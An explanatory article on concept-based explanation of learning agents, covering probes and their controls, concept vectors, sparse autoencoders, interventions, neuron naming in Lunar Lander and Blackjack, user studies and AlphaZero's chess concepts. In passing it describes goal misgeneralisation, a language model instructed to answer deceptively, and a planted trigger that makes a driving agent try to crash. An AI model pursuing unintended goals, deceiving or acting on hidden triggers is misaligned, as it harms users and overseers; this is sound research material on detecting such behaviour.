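# Human-understandable concepts for explaining learning agents and testing how they generalise

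## What a concept is and how one is looked for inside an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions. Examples include a chess program, the controller of a simulated spacecraft, and a language model working on a task. Many agents learn by reinforcement. A training program gives the agent a number, called the reward, for what it does, and adjusts the agent so that behaviour with high reward becomes more common. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines what the agent does based on what it observes. The policy is usually a neural network, which passes its input through a series of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. These numbers are the network's activations, and the activations that a situation produces are the network's representation of that situation.

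An agent's input consists of raw attributes, such as the colour of a pixel or the coordinates of a piece. People rarely explain behaviour at that level. They say that the king is unsafe, or that a box is about to slide left. Researchers who work on concept-based explanation look inside the policy for something that corresponds to these human concepts, then test whether it affects what the agent does. One motive is safety, because designers who can see that an agent wins for a reason they recognise have some basis for predicting what it will do in untested situations.

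### From attributes to concepts

A concept here is a function that takes a situation and returns a yes or no, a category, or a number. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess knowledge in a program that had learned only by playing itself. They define a concept as any user-specified function from the network's input to a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Because the definition doesn't depend on the network's internals, anyone can compute the concept for every position first and then check whether the agent has anything like it.

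A composite concept combines several attributes or simpler concepts. If 0 stands for false and 1 for true, AND is the minimum of the values, OR is the maximum, and NOT is 1 minus the value. The same rules apply to values between 0 and 1, which are degrees of truth, not probabilities. If "near the wall" has the value 0.7 and "moving fast" has 0.4, then "near the wall and moving fast" has 0.4, whereas two independent events with those probabilities would occur together 28% of the time. Other composites express a relation between objects, such as "same colour" or "left of", or a change over time, such as "getting closer".

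In a grid world, an agent moves one step at a time on a board of squares, picks up keys and opens doors. The raw attributes are the contents of each square, the colour of each object and the colour of any key the agent holds. The concept "this door can be opened" has three parts. "Key held" is a single attribute. "Colours match" is a relation between the key and the door, and it is 0 when the agent holds no key. "Path clear" is a relation among many squares. Each route to the door has a value, which is the minimum of "this square is free" along the route, and "path clear" is the maximum of these values over all routes. The door can be opened to the degree min(key held, colours match, path clear). A concept can also involve time, such as "the way to the door has just closed", which is min(path clear one step ago, 1 − path clear now).

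| Situation | Key held | Colours match | Path clear | Door can be opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: matching key, open way | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: no key, open way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: key of another colour, open way | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: matching key, wall in the way | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the training levels contain only situations A and B. Then "key held" and "door can be opened" have the same value throughout training, and an agent that heads for the door whenever it holds any key gets full reward. "Key held" is a shortcut, a cue that matches the right answer in training but is not what the task tests.

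Saying that this agent "has" the concept of an openable door can mean three things. It can mean that the concept is readable, so that an observer can work out its value from the activations. Showing this requires accurate prediction on situations held back from the fitting, compared with suitable controls. It can also mean that the agent uses the concept, so that changing the part of the representation that carries it changes the agent's action to match. Showing this requires an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or inputs. Finally, it can mean that this use carries over to situations unlike those of training. Showing this requires new situations in which the concept and its likely stand-ins disagree, as they do in C and D.

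People easily mistake one of these claims for another. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the prompts tested. Neither result justifies a claim about new jailbreaks, the prompts people devise to get round a refusal.

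### Probes and their controls

The most common tool for reading a concept is the probe, a small model that predicts the concept from a network's activations. The researcher collects thousands of situations, computes the concept's value in each, runs the network on them and records the activations z at one layer. A linear probe then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is as close as possible to the concept's value. For a yes/no concept, the function 1/(1 + e^−x) first converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training the probe doesn't change the network. McGrath and colleagues also penalised large weights, which drives most of them to zero, because each layer of their network gives 16,384 activations and a probe with that many weights can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

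Whether 87.8% would be a high accuracy for the probe depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov (2021) raises this question in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method.

A probe's accuracy can be compared with that of always giving the most frequent answer. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes policies trained by reinforcement learning, reports how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy a probe closes: (accuracy − majority)/(1 − majority), where "majority" is the baseline's accuracy. If the door is closed to the agent in 90% of situations, a probe with 92% accuracy has a poor score of (0.92 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.2. An agent's behaviour also determines which situations it meets, so an agent that seldom wanders off without its key supplies few examples of closed doors. The paper therefore repeats the probe on situations from random play.

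The probe can also be compared with one trained on the raw input. Layers cannot add information about the concept that the input lacked, but they can rearrange what the input contains into a form that a simple probe can read. For example, if keys and doors are each red or blue and all four combinations are equally common, no linear rule on the raw colours can classify "colours match" correctly for more than three of the four. A linear probe that reaches 98% on the fifth layer has therefore picked up a comparison that the earlier layers carried out. It is still wise to probe an untrained copy of the network, because random layers also mix their inputs, and Belinkov cites several studies in which probes read a surprising amount from them.

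The third control concerns the probe's own capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probed it for parts of speech. For the control they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at each occurrence, so that a probe could succeed only by learning the list by heart. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

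- linear probe: 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0
- probe with one hidden layer: 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5

The more complex probe is very slightly more accurate, but its selectivity shows that it could have learned almost any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking by selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

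Board positions rarely repeat, so there is no fixed vocabulary to which random tags could be attached. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an agent for the board game Hex. As a control, they moved the contents of every square to another square, using the same random scramble for every board. The scrambled boards hold the same information but lose the patterns that matter in Hex. Researchers now design the control around the confound they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. States from early steps succeed more often than those from late steps, so a probe could score well by detecting the step alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same step, and the real probes still score higher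 by an average of 0.284 and 0.263 in two models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A small gap, or low selectivity, would mean that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). It would not prove that the information is absent.

Controls of this kind don't rule out confounders. A probe trained to detect "door can be opened" on situations A and B is equally a probe for "key held", because the two labels match in both situations. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own chess results, testing on held-out positions can show that the probe works on new positions, but not whether it has found the concept or something correlated with it.

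### Highlighted pixels and concept vectors

A saliency map, an older way of explaining a network that works from images, colours each pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. In the grid world, it may highlight the door. But the door's colour, its position and whether it can be opened all lie on the same pixels, so the map doesn't show which of them mattered. The concept "path clear" has no region of its own. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) states the question we want to answer: "Which concept mattered more?"

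In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people interpret saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was correct. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at the maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right.

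Their alternative starts from examples. To define "striped", collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, record the activations of both at one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v. Now take an input x and let h be the network's score for some output, "zebra" for a picture or "go to the door" for an agent. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

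S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) are the activations and ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each of them. With three activations, a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of inputs in a class for which this happens:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

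Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely followed what the networks had relied on. Unlike a probe's accuracy, the TCAV score takes the network's output into account, which is a real advance. However, it counts only the sign of each sensitivity, and each sensitivity is a derivative, which describes a vanishingly small step. The score therefore does not measure how much behaviour would change if the concept were absent.

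### Features found without labels

Probes and concept vectors share a limitation: someone has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does without that choice. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations h as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₖdₖ

in which the directions d are fixed after training and only a few of the strengths f differ from zero for any one input. Training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. The list of features is long (16,384 for one layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 in a common public set). People then inspect the inputs on which a feature is active and give it a name.

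The weak point of this method is the name given to each feature. Joshi and colleagues observe that the procedure finds one sparse description of the activations but does not show that it is the only one. A label that predicts when a feature fires can still be wrong about what the feature does, and automatic labelling can score well even on random structure. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports recent tests in which autoencoder features gave weaker control over behaviour than features learned with labels, and did not consistently beat ordinary probes. The method is still useful for generating hypotheses about an agent whose concepts nobody can guess.

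### Interventions

Many interventions rest on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends this idea to models that control robots. It describes how to measure a concept by projecting activations onto its direction, and how to change the concept by moving activations along that direction. For a direction v of length 1, the edit h + αv adds an amount α of the concept, and h − (h·v)v removes the component of h along v. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher subtracts the chosen features' terms from the sum. The network then finishes its computation from the edited activations, and the researcher checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as expected for that concept. In the grid world, removing "door can be opened" should stop the agent from walking to the door without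 changing its other movements.

An edit also needs a control, since any large enough disturbance changes behaviour. *When Does Reward Teach State?* compares each edit with one of the same size in a random direction. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may also push the network's activations into a region that no real situation produces, where its behaviour may be incoherent. Changing the input instead avoids this problem, but changing one concept can also change another. In their example, a queen is pinned in front of its king, so moving it out of danger would put the king in check.

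Suppressing a concept can test whether an agent uses it, but the result depends on how the concept is suppressed. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go agent with a concept bottleneck, a layer that forces the model to decide using only a set of concepts. The agent won every game against the program GnuGo, but only 51.8% when one concept, active in 15.4% of positions, was suppressed. This drop alone is not strong evidence that the agent used the concept, because suppression meant playing a random legal move whenever the concept was active, and random moves in 15% of positions could make many good players lose. The results for other concepts are better evidence. Suppressing any one of 60 others in the same way lowered the win rate by less than five percentage points, though this comparison also depends on how often each concept was active.

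### Information that is present and unused

The main objection to probing is that a network may contain information it never uses. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. A probe of one such network identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 82.9%, for a network of the same design trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data, where the task did require tense.

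Much of the unneeded information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% for that design. The objection may therefore be weaker for an agent that learns a game from scratch. It still applies, because Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded properties that were scattered through the training data as pure noise.

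Experiments that alter a network's activations give mixed evidence on whether it uses the information a probe can read. Belinkov recounts one in which nudging activations according to a probe for singular and plural improved a language model's grammar, which suggests the model uses that information, and another in which erasing properties that probes read easily often did little harm. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that the broader category a word belongs to can be read from four newer models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the directions that carry the category only weakly affect the words it predicts. Auditing a network by probe accuracy will therefore produce false alarms, as *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns in a review of methods for finding shortcuts. For example, a patient's sex may be readable from a network that interprets medical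 images but play no part in its diagnosis.

Tiwari and colleagues examined the gap feature by feature. They took a working probe for truth in Gemma 2, which had been instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split the probe into sparse-autoencoder features. Of the 16 features that the probe weighted most, only 2 were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The size of this difference is less certain than its direction, because when they chose the features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

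Recent work on causal concept explanations tries to build in the link during training. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that flies one aircraft in formation behind another, using four concepts from pilots' vocabulary: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Two of the four apply at any moment. An earlier explanatory model wrapped around the policy predicted the concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy on the two pairs. Rountree and colleagues then built hybrid representations, taking the parts for some concepts from one flight situation and the rest from another, and measured how much the steering command changed when they swapped a single part. The two concepts that applied accounted for 50% of the effect, as expected if the effect were spread evenly over all four regardless of meaning.

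Their design penalises effects from concepts that do not apply and rewards those that do apply for jointly producing the expert's action. It raised the share to 94.5%, though the same architecture without those training terms already reached 88.1%. In a separate test, mislabelling a tenth of the examples cut the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy stayed at about 96% and so did not reveal the problem. These figures describe the wrapper, which learns to reproduce the original policy's performance, and not the inner workings of that policy. The standard also suits some tasks better than others. For a bird classifier, the absence of a crest is good evidence and should affect the classification.

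### New situations

A situation is out-of-distribution if it differs from those seen in training. Evidence that an agent uses a concept in familiar situations does not guarantee that it will do so in these. Joshi and colleagues cite cases where researchers located the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, confirmed this by removing them, and then found that the explanation failed on other kinds of input. The direct check is a behavioural test, which puts the agent in a situation where it succeeds only if it acts as the concept requires, such as a Hex or Go position with one winning reply. Situation C is such a test for the grid world, provided there is a second, matching key to fetch.

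Agents can fail such tests in two ways. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a treasure, which in training always lies behind a green door. In the new levels, the treasure lies behind a red door, and the green door leads to an empty room. One agent loses its skill, bumping into walls and never picking up a key. Another goes straight to the green key, avoids every obstacle, opens the green door and walks into the empty room. This second failure, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations, is called goal misgeneralisation.

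Both agents score zero, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart. The agent at the green door fails because it chooses the wrong door. A probe for "this door can be opened" would not reveal this, since that concept may be readable, in use and correct in every new level. To find it out, researchers have to build levels with both doors within reach and the treasure behind the red one, and record which door the agent heads for.

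## Lunar Lander: naming neurons and explaining moves with combined concepts

Probing means looking for a given concept in the activations, but one can also start from a single neuron and look for the concept that best describes when it is active. Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) did this in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for small networks that play Lunar Lander and Blackjack. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft falls towards a landing pad while the agent fires its left, right or main engine, or none. The input is eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, tilt, how fast the craft is turning, and whether each of its two legs touches the ground. In Blackjack, the agent sees the sum of its cards, the dealer's open card, and whether it holds an ace that can count as 11 without taking the sum above 21. It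 then hits (takes another card) or sticks (stops).

For each game, they trained a value network that estimates how much reward will follow each possible action, so the agent can take the action with the highest estimate. They examined the 64 neurons in the last layer before these estimates.

### From a neuron to a formula

They cut each input variable into intervals, and each interval gives a yes/no concept, such as "horizontal position between −0.25 and 0". Horizontal position has six intervals and height has seven. In Blackjack, every possible sum and every dealer's card is a separate concept. They then combine these concepts using AND, OR and NOT into formulas of up to five terms.

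Next they ran the network on 10,000 states and counted a neuron as "on" wherever its activation was above zero. A formula's score is its Jaccard overlap with the neuron:

J = (states where the neuron is on and the formula is true) / (states where at least one of these holds)

Here is the calculation for eight invented states and the formula "left leg down OR right leg down":

| State | Activation | Neuron on | Left leg down | Right leg down | Either leg down |
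|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is on in states 1, 3, 5 and 6, and the formula is true in states 1, 3, 6 and 8. They overlap in three of the five states where either holds, so J = 3/5 = 0.6. "Left leg down" alone would score 2/4 = 0.5 and "right leg down" alone 2/5 = 0.4, so the combination matches the neuron better than either concept alone. J excludes states 2, 4 and 7, where neither holds. If these counted as matches, a neuron that is rarely on would match any formula that is rarely true.

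Blackjack has 33 building blocks, which allow about 20 billion ways of writing a five-term formula once negations are included. That is too many to try, so Jiang and colleagues use beam search. The program combines the building blocks in pairs, scores the results, keeps the ten best, and combines those again, repeating until it reaches the length limit. The best formula found becomes the neuron's name. The search can miss the best formula overall, because a pair that scores badly may be part of a longer formula that scores well.

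### What the neurons respond to

In Lunar Lander, neuron 19 is on when either leg touches the ground. Neuron 41 is on when the craft is nearly vertical and its left leg is in the air, and neuron 21 when it moves to the right at more than a slight speed and is not just left of the pad's centre. Jiang and colleagues describe these neurons as a control hierarchy that runs from detecting contact up to strategy. But all of them sit in the same layer, where no neuron feeds into another, so the hierarchy is one of descriptions. They give no overlap scores for this game. For Blackjack they do, along with the weights by which each neuron raises or lowers the two estimates:

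| Neuron | Formula, in words | Overlap | Weight on "stick" | Weight on "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player's sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player's sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 17 | Dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player's sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | A mix of no ace, sum 20, sum 21 and dealer's ten | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

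Neuron 28 is the best case. Its formula fits closely and matches a rule Blackjack players know, to stop at 17 or above.

The score for neuron 6 is less impressive than it looks, because its formula is true of most hands. Suppose a neuron is on in 90% of states and an unrelated formula is true in 90%. Both will hold in 81% of states and at least one in 99%, which gives an overlap of 0.82. If both figures were 50%, the overlap would be 0.33. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often each neuron is on, or compare their results with an untrained network or shuffled concepts. They also score each formula on the states the search used to pick it.

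The formulas also look more compositional than they are. A person would write "17 or 18 or 19 or 20 or 21" as "at least 17", and the formula has five terms only because each sum is a separate building block. "Nearly vertical" is two intervals joined by OR only because the building blocks split tilt at zero. Of the five Blackjack neurons, only neuron 60 combines different attributes, and it has the lowest overlap. Its formula is printed without brackets and can be read in several ways, only one of which fits the paper's description of a 20 or 21 without an ace against a dealer's ten.

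The paper names seven of the 64 neurons in the Lunar Lander network and five of the 64 in the Blackjack network as representative examples. It is unknown what the rest look like or how many have no good formula.

### Changing the input

To check the names, Jiang and colleagues altered a state so that a neuron's formula became false, then watched the neuron and the action. In Lunar Lander they chose neuron 5, which contributes strongly to firing the left engine. Writing x for horizontal position, its formula is:

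(x not in −0.25 to 0 AND tilt not in −1 to −0.15 AND (sideways speed in −0.4 to 0.2 OR x in 0.25 to 0.4)) OR tilt in 0.15 to 1

The craft was at x = 0.27 with a tilt of 0.13, drifting left at 0.13. The formula was true, the neuron's activation was 4.00, and the agent fired the left engine. Moving the craft to x = −0.24 and changing nothing else made the formula false. The activation fell to −4.48 and the agent fired the main engine.

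The formula does not exactly match "right of the pad", although the neuron seems to detect that. At x = −0.3 the craft is outside the excluded interval again, so the formula predicts that the neuron comes back on, whereas "right of the pad" predicts that it stays off. A test at −0.3 would distinguish the two readings, but the paper reports only the move to −0.24.

The Blackjack tests follow the same pattern. With the dealer showing 9, changing the player's sum from 20 to 14 lowered neuron 28's value from 2.044 to −1.030, and the agent hit instead of sticking. Changing the player's sum from 6 to 17 switched neuron 13 off, and the agent stuck instead of hitting. With the player on 15, changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 switched neuron 17 off, and the agent again chose to stick.

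Jiang and colleagues conclude that the concepts capture the logic of the network's decisions. The fact that the agent hits on 14 is weak evidence for this, because any competent player does the same.

Changing the sum also changes the input to all 64 neurons, so the action could switch even if neuron 28 contributed nothing. Intervening on the neuron would mean keeping the hand at 20, setting neuron 28 to zero and checking whether the agent now hits. The change in the neuron's activation also adds little evidence, because Blackjack has at most 420 distinct inputs. The 10,000 sampled states therefore probably included the altered hand, which the overlap score would already have counted.

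The output weights are better evidence that the network uses the neuron. At an activation of 2.044, neuron 28 adds 0.758 to the estimate for sticking and 0.321 to the estimate for hitting, a difference of 0.437 in favour of sticking. The paper doesn't give the contributions of the other 63 neurons, so we can't tell whether this difference ever decides a move.

### Choosing the vocabulary

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design the building blocks by hand. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate part of this work for agents that decide from concepts alone. They count a concept as important if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions.

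Their example is a loop of four positions, where the agent earns 1 for each step it begins at position 1 or 3 and can stay or move either way. Suppose each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth. An agent that knows only whether its position is even stays on odd positions and moves off even ones. It earns 10 from an odd start and 9 from an even one, and the average of 9.5 is the best possible. An agent that knows only whether its position is divisible by 3 can't tell 1, 2 and 4 apart. It has to move off all three to reach position 3, so it leaves position 1, where it should stay, and averages 9.1.

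Let ε be the largest difference in any action's value between two states that the concepts fail to separate, and let γ be the discount per step, here 0.9. The agent then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy. For "even", ε is 0 and so is the loss. For "divisible by 3", staying is worth 10 at position 1 and 8.1 at position 2, so ε = 1.9 and the bound is 380, although the true loss is at most 0.9. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is close to zero, and the main support for the method comes from its results. On several benchmarks, the chosen concepts matched or beat sets that people had picked. A person or a language model still has to supply the candidate concepts.

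### Explaining a choice in the user's own words

A formula for a neuron may be accurate without helping anyone understand the agent, and Jiang and colleagues didn't run any tests with people. Baier, Keane and colleagues also point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that knowing which features drove one action doesn't tell a user how that action serves the agent's long-term aim.

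In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), the user proposes an alternative plan, and the program explains why it would fail or have a higher cost. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reaches a key by jumping over a skull, at a total cost of 20. If the user asks why the agent doesn't walk left, the program answers that moving left requires that there be no skull on the left. If the user asks why the agent doesn't attack the skull (a move added for the example), the program answers that attacking with a skull on the left has a cost of at least 500.

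The vocabulary comes from users, who supply examples of each concept so that a classifier can learn to recognise it. To find a missing precondition, the program lists every concept that was absent when the action failed, then samples nearby states. If the action succeeds in a state where a listed concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, so the program removes it. If no concepts remain, the program reports that the user's vocabulary lacks the necessary concept. For costs, it takes the lowest cost observed for the action in sampled states where the concept holds. Because classifiers make mistakes, the full version adjusts probabilities instead of removing concepts immediately. For one Montezuma plan, it gave the correct precondition a probability of only 0.511, because the concept was so common that its presence was weak evidence.

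Graduate students preferred these explanations to a bare statement of the failing action in 19 of 20 responses, and to a bare list of costs in 16 of 20. A second experiment measured students' understanding using a version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which they had to turn on a switch before any box would move. After an illegal move, one group saw the missing precondition and the other saw a saliency map. The 23 students shown concepts finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for the 25 shown saliency maps.

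The difference is large, but the concept group had in effect received the hidden rule in words. The students learned how the game works. The explanations describe the consequences of actions, and the program can produce these explanations whether or not the agent's network represents "skull on the left".

### State2Explanation

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) requires a concept not only to be a function of the situation but also to come from human knowledge of the domain, be relevant to the goal, and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" meets these requirements, but "knight on A4" does not. Most of the intervals in the neuron study would not meet them either.

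Their system learns to match moves with explanations. One network turns the states before and after a move into a list of numbers s, and another turns a sentence into a list e of the same length. Training minimises the average of

(‖s − e‖ − y)²

where ‖s − e‖ is the distance between the lists, and y is 0 if the sentence fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs end up close together and mismatched pairs about 1 apart. For a new move, the system returns the nearest sentence, for example that a Connect Four move takes the centre and makes three in a row. It retrieved the right sentence almost always in Lunar Lander and about 88% of the time in Connect Four. Das and colleagues also used the matches to decide which moves should earn extra reward in training. Their Connect Four agent then needed about 200,000 fewer training samples to reach a similar win rate.

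The word "because" in these sentences may not give the agent's actual reason for a move. The researchers wrote rules that label each move from the game state, and in Lunar Lander the concepts come from the game's own reward function. A different agent that made the same move in the same state would get the same explanation, even if its reasons were different.

To see whether the explanations help, they recruited 75 novices for Connect Four and 105 for Lunar Lander, 15 to a group. Each person played three scored games, watched an expert agent with one type of explanation, and played three more. The figures are the average change in reward per move, on a normalised scale:

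| What the group saw with the expert's moves | Connect Four | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | −0.051 |
| The name of the action | −0.041 | −0.049 |
| The action's estimated value against the others | −0.104 | −0.067 |
| Concepts, retrieved by the system | 0.215 | −0.043 |
| Concepts, assigned by the rules | 0.256 | not tested |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered | not tested | 0.034 |
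| Retrieved concepts, grouped over time | not tested | 0.100 |
| Retrieved concepts, filtered and grouped | not tested | 0.156 |

The concepts helped in Connect Four, but in Lunar Lander they made no difference until the researchers edited them by filtering and grouping. Filtering removes reasons that aren't urgent, such as position when the craft is already near the centre, and grouping merges a run of similar moves into one sentence. Only the combination gave a significant gain over no explanation, of roughly one standard deviation.

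The unedited version seems to have failed because the sentences, though true, hardly distinguished one move from another. In the training data, all but 809 of the 323,507 labelled examples give the same three reasons: the move brings the craft closer to the centre, slows it and reduces its tilt.

The Connect Four result has its own weakness, because the score rewards the concepts that the explanations teach. It gives 1 point for three in a row, 1 for the centre, 5 for blocking a win and 10 for winning. People who had just read that the centre is good would score higher for playing there, even if they won no more games.

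### Do people understand the agent better?

Every group in the State2Explanation study tended to believe that it had improved, including the people who saw no explanations. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between perceived and actual understanding in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents in Ms. Pacman to pursue four different goals, one of which was to lose a life quickly, and asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with video clips of similar moments from training, 34.9% with forecasts of future reward, 28.7% with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5% with saliency maps. Yet they rated their understanding of the clips and the action sentences almost equally, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. None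 of the four methods used concepts, but the test would suit concept explanations well, because observers of an otherwise competent agent most need to notice when its goal is wrong.

In a more common test, people predict the agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predicted actions better after reading generated explanations than with none, and about as well as with explanations by human experts. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that explanations in this kind of test can't mention the next action, even where a useful explanation would.

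Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied advice in blackjack in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. They gave 104 people, none of them professional players, a concept bottleneck model that recognised the cards, reported concepts such as the player's sum, and suggested a move. With an accurate model, people who saw only the suggestion chose the best move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw the concepts. With a deliberately weakened model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. Across both models, the benefit of concepts was just significant (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Some people could also correct the concepts and see the suggestion change. Those who did so agreed with the model more often but were not significantly more accurate.

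Furby and colleagues also had 12 skin specialists judge ten images each with a similar model, which was right on 70% of the images. Specialists agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images where they left its concepts alone. Where they changed a concept, they had agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time. The researchers took this to suggest that experimenting with concepts curbs over-trust, but specialists may also have changed concepts mainly when an answer already looked wrong.

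People can also use concepts to search an agent's behaviour. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), users pick terms such as "lane 1" and "behind a car" from menus, and the program finds matching video clips of a driving agent. The researchers planted a fault that made the car start trying to crash once it was both in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Thirteen students with some training in AI looked for the trigger. Four of the eight who could search by concept gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips.

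There were very few students, and how they reached their answers is more informative than the totals. Four of the five with fixed clips included the right trigger among their first guesses, but three then rejected it for a broader, partly correct one. They complained that they couldn't call up the clips that would show which was right. Students who could search tried "above" without "lane 2", or the reverse, much as situations C and D separate the parts of "this door can be opened". They could still search only recorded behaviour, so they could not have found a fault whose trigger never arose in the recordings.

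## Chess: which human concepts AlphaZero's network encodes

Chess players use a much richer set of concepts than the intervals that described Lunar Lander, and programmers have already written many of these concepts as code. DeepMind's AlphaZero could not have copied them from people, because it started with random weights and reached a superhuman level only by playing against itself.

McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, chose AlphaZero because it learned chess without data from human games. Most earlier reports of human concepts inside networks concerned image classifiers and language models, which were trained on data that people had written or labelled, so the concepts could have come from that data. If a concept like king safety turns up in AlphaZero, it must have come from the game itself or from the network's design.

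AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves before choosing its next move. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search, so their findings concern something more like a player's first impression of a position than calculation.

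### Concepts, positions and probes

The concepts came from two places. Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, scores a position by adding up terms that programmers wrote by hand, and these terms supplied 93 concepts. McGrath and colleagues programmed another 116 themselves. Most are composites:

| Concept | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Material (simple version) | Pawns + 3 × knights + 3 × bishops + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens |
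| Knight fork | A knight attacks two more valuable pieces AND is not pinned to its king |
| Mate threat | The opponent could give checkmate at once if it were the opponent's turn |
| Mobility | A score that depends on how many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | A score that combines attackers near the king, the pawns that shelter it and other factors |

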